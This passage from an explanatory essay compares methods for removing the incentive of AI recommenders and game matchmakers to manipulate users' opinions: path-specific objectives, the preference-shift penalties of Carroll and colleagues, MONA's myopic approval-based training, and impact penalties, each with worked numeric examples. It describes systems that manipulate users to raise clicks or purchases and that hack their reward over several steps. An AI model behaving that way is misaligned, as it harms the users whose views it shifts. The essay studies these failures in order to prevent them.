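One example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The software chooses each new player's first opponent. If it picks a strong opponent with an expensive weapon, the new player loses, blames the loss on the weapon and buys one. To stop this, the designers score each match by what the player would have bought if he had kept his original ranking of the weapons.

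This works if the choice is between an ordinary sword and an expensive, flashy sword that is no better in play. The player learns the same skills from either opponent, and only his ranking of the weapons differs. He would buy the cheaper sword under his original ranking, so the software gains nothing by advertising the flashy one.

If the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace, a player who loses to a mace both overrates maces and begins to learn how to use one. The software has to predict the purchases of a player who has learned about maces but kept his original ranking. Its records contain no such player, because the two changes always occur together.

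Suppose the sword costs 4 and the mace 10. Two models fit the records equally well:

- If purchases depend on the ranking, restoring the original ranking makes the player buy the sword. The match against the mace scores 4.
- If purchases depend on the player's skills, restoring the ranking changes nothing. The match against the mace scores 10.

If the software learns the second model, it will keep matching new players against opponents with maces, as it did before the designers changed the objective. More data might include a few of the missing cases, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that these could be unusual. For example, an artist might buy the mace for its looks without noticing how powerful it seemed, and the software would then choose everybody's opponent based on what the artist did.

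Koen Holtman, who had developed similar objectives for agents that take several actions, replied in comments. He agreed that the method does not prevent influence, and pointed out that if every available post changes opinions, opinions will change whatever the recommender chooses. But he argued that the method removes a real reason to change them. In his example, a recommender plans five links in a row, about either cats or pandas. A user follows each cat link with probability 0.5. The user follows the first panda link with probability 0.4, but after following it becomes so fond of pandas that they follow all the rest.

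The pandas earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, while the cats earn about 0.97, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the calculation holds the user's opinion of pandas at its original level, he follows every panda link with probability 0.4. The pandas then score about 0.66 and the recommender shows cats.

Holtman also objected to how Armstrong and Gorman had drawn the game. In their diagram, the choice of opponent affects purchases only through the player's ranking and skills. He added a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, since an opponent who stole all of a player's possessions would also cause the player to buy replacements. If designers are worried about skills as well as rankings, they can hold both at their original values. Each further variable they held in this way would make the software less able to maximise purchases. Holtman thought that if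 this was the aim, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

A member of Carey's team also replied, agreeing that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect without having an incentive to control it. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse, because an agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

Armstrong seems right about systems that learn from records. In the recommender's records, 300 users stayed calm after the polarising post, so the designers can estimate how often such users click. If the post had agitated everybody, the designers would have to guess the click rate for calm users. Under the neutral baseline, the polarising post would win if their guess was above 0.25 and lose if it was below. But this objection is about estimating the score, so it does not apply to a simulator that can combine a mace player's skills with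 a new player's ranking. Holding both variables fixed also answers the objection, provided that the designers have noticed both. Holtman says the method "suppresses" an incentive, which is more cautious than "removes" and suits systems that have to learn their model from data.

Another practical difficulty he raised is that a recommender can't easily separate what users thought before seeing a post from what they thought afterwards. It has to work out their original opinions from clicks, usually by grouping them with similar users. Showing each training user only one post would solve this, but would leave so little data that the recommendations might become much worse.

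### Inferring preferences from click histories

A year later, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to infer users' changing preferences from longer click histories. They assumed knowledge of how a user with given preferences chooses from a list of items, but not of how preferences change.

Their method trains a neural network on past lists and clicks. The network estimates the user's current preferences, and the assumed rule turns these into a predicted click. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match users' actual clicks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designers draw preferences from the network's estimate, have the recommender pick a list, simulate the user's click, add it to the user's history and repeat.

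The assumed rule makes the counterfactual calculation possible. It specifies how users would choose from a polarising list if they had the preferences that another recommender would have given them, a combination that never occurs. The rule also has to hold regardless of how users acquired those preferences. Carroll and colleagues also need past data from varied recommenders, because the network has to predict responses to sequences of posts that nobody has yet seen.

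They use the forecasts to compare the preference changes a recommender causes with what they call safe shifts, which are preference changes the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is no change. Another is the change that would occur if the recommender chose items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. They then measure how much engagement the recommender's choices get from users with the preferences it produces, and subtract the engagement the same choices would get from users with the preferences a safe shift would produce.

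For the polarising post, with opinions after the neutral post as the safe ones, this difference is 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.20, which is the total indirect effect through opinion. Subtracting all of it from the post's clicks leaves 0.28, the post's score under the path-specific objective. The two proposals are therefore similar, and both require the designers to choose a suitable baseline. If the recommender has only two posts and the baseline is to choose between them at random, 45% of users end up agitated and the polarising post still scores higher.

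Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. The trained network predicted the changes almost as well as a calculation that used the true model. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and one that optimised only for the next click did so to a lesser degree. On the measure of engagement and safe shifts, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty.

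These results show that the method can work when the assumed choice rule is right, but not that the rule is right for real users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the penalty will sometimes count harmless changes against a recommender.

### Removing the reward for later effects

The training method in *MONA* removes incentives without requiring designers to identify a delicate variable. An agent trained only on the immediate reward for each action would never plan ahead, so the method adds a second term:

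reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can learn to take useful first steps because the overseer approves of them, but its training does not reward it for how those steps turn out.

*MONA* uses this to argue explicitly about incentives. Suppose an agent could get more reward later by following a strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Taking the first step would bring no extra approval or immediate reward, and would probably have some disadvantage, so the agent has no reason to learn the strategy. In Holtman's example, the agent would show the cat link, which has the better chance of an immediate click, unless the overseer thought getting people interested in pandas was a good idea.

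This method protects every later variable at once, but only from effects that take more than one step. In the original recommender, the polarising post agitates the user before he clicks, so it still earns an immediate reward of 0.48. The agent will choose the neutral post only if the overseer's approval of it is more than 0.16 higher than for the polarising post. *MONA* presents the method as a trade-off that reduces multi-step reward hacking but leaves the single-step kind, which the paper argues is easier to deal with.

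### Penalising the change instead

If the designers want fewer agitated users, whatever the reason for the agitation, they can include that in the objective. An impact penalty subtracts an amount that grows with a variable's distance from its baseline value. Compared with the neutral post, the polarising post raises the share of agitated users by 0.5. With a penalty weight λ, the scores are:

- Neutral post: 0.32
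- Polarising post: 0.48 − 0.5λ

The neutral post scores higher once λ exceeds 0.32. In the version where calm users click on the polarising post 0.35 times, that post gets 0.525 actual clicks, and the neutral post scores higher once λ exceeds 0.41. The penalty prevents the side effect that the path-specific objective allowed. It is also easier to estimate, because the designers can measure the share of agitated users after each post in an ordinary experiment.

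But the penalty adds a path from opinion to the agent's score, and Carey points out that this creates an instrumental control incentive. With λ = 1, the recommender shows the neutral post and scores 0.32. If users held the opinions that the polarising post would have given them, it would score 0.37 − 0.5 = −0.13, so it now has an incentive to keep users calm.

Whether that is a good thing depends on what else changes opinions. Suppose outside activists agitate 70% of users, whether they see the neutral post or the polarising one. The recommender also has a soothing post, which brings the share back down to 20% but gets only 0.20 clicks from users in any mood. Let the penalty have a weight of 1 and apply to any agitation above 20%, and let the path-specific objective use the neutral post as its baseline:

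| | Score with penalty | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.37 − 0.50 = −0.13 | 0.37 |
| Polarising post | 0.48 − 0.50 = −0.02 | 0.48 |
| Soothing post | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The recommender works against the activists under the penalty, but shows the polarising post when given the path-specific objective, because users would also be agitated after seeing the neutral post.

Carey uses a similar contrast to match methods to aims. If designers are worried that a recommender will manipulate users, but are happy for them to discover new interests, a path-specific objective is appropriate because it leaves opinions free to change. If designers know how a variable should behave and want to keep it that way, they should use an impact penalty. His example is a recommender that is supposed to protect users from extremist content made by others.

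A penalty also requires the designers to specify what they want, which is already the difficulty with delicate variables. They have to choose a measure of agitation, and the recommender will optimize that measure. If they count angry comments, it may learn to show posts that nobody comments on.

A penalty works better for the family quarrels. They have no effect on clicks, so protecting them with a path-specific objective would leave the polarising post's score at 0.48. Most people would agree that fewer quarrels are better, so the designers could subtract λ times the post's increase in quarrels (0.8) from its score. The neutral post would then score higher if λ exceeded 0.2. A company could reasonably combine a penalty for quarrels with a path-specific objective for political opinions in the same recommender.
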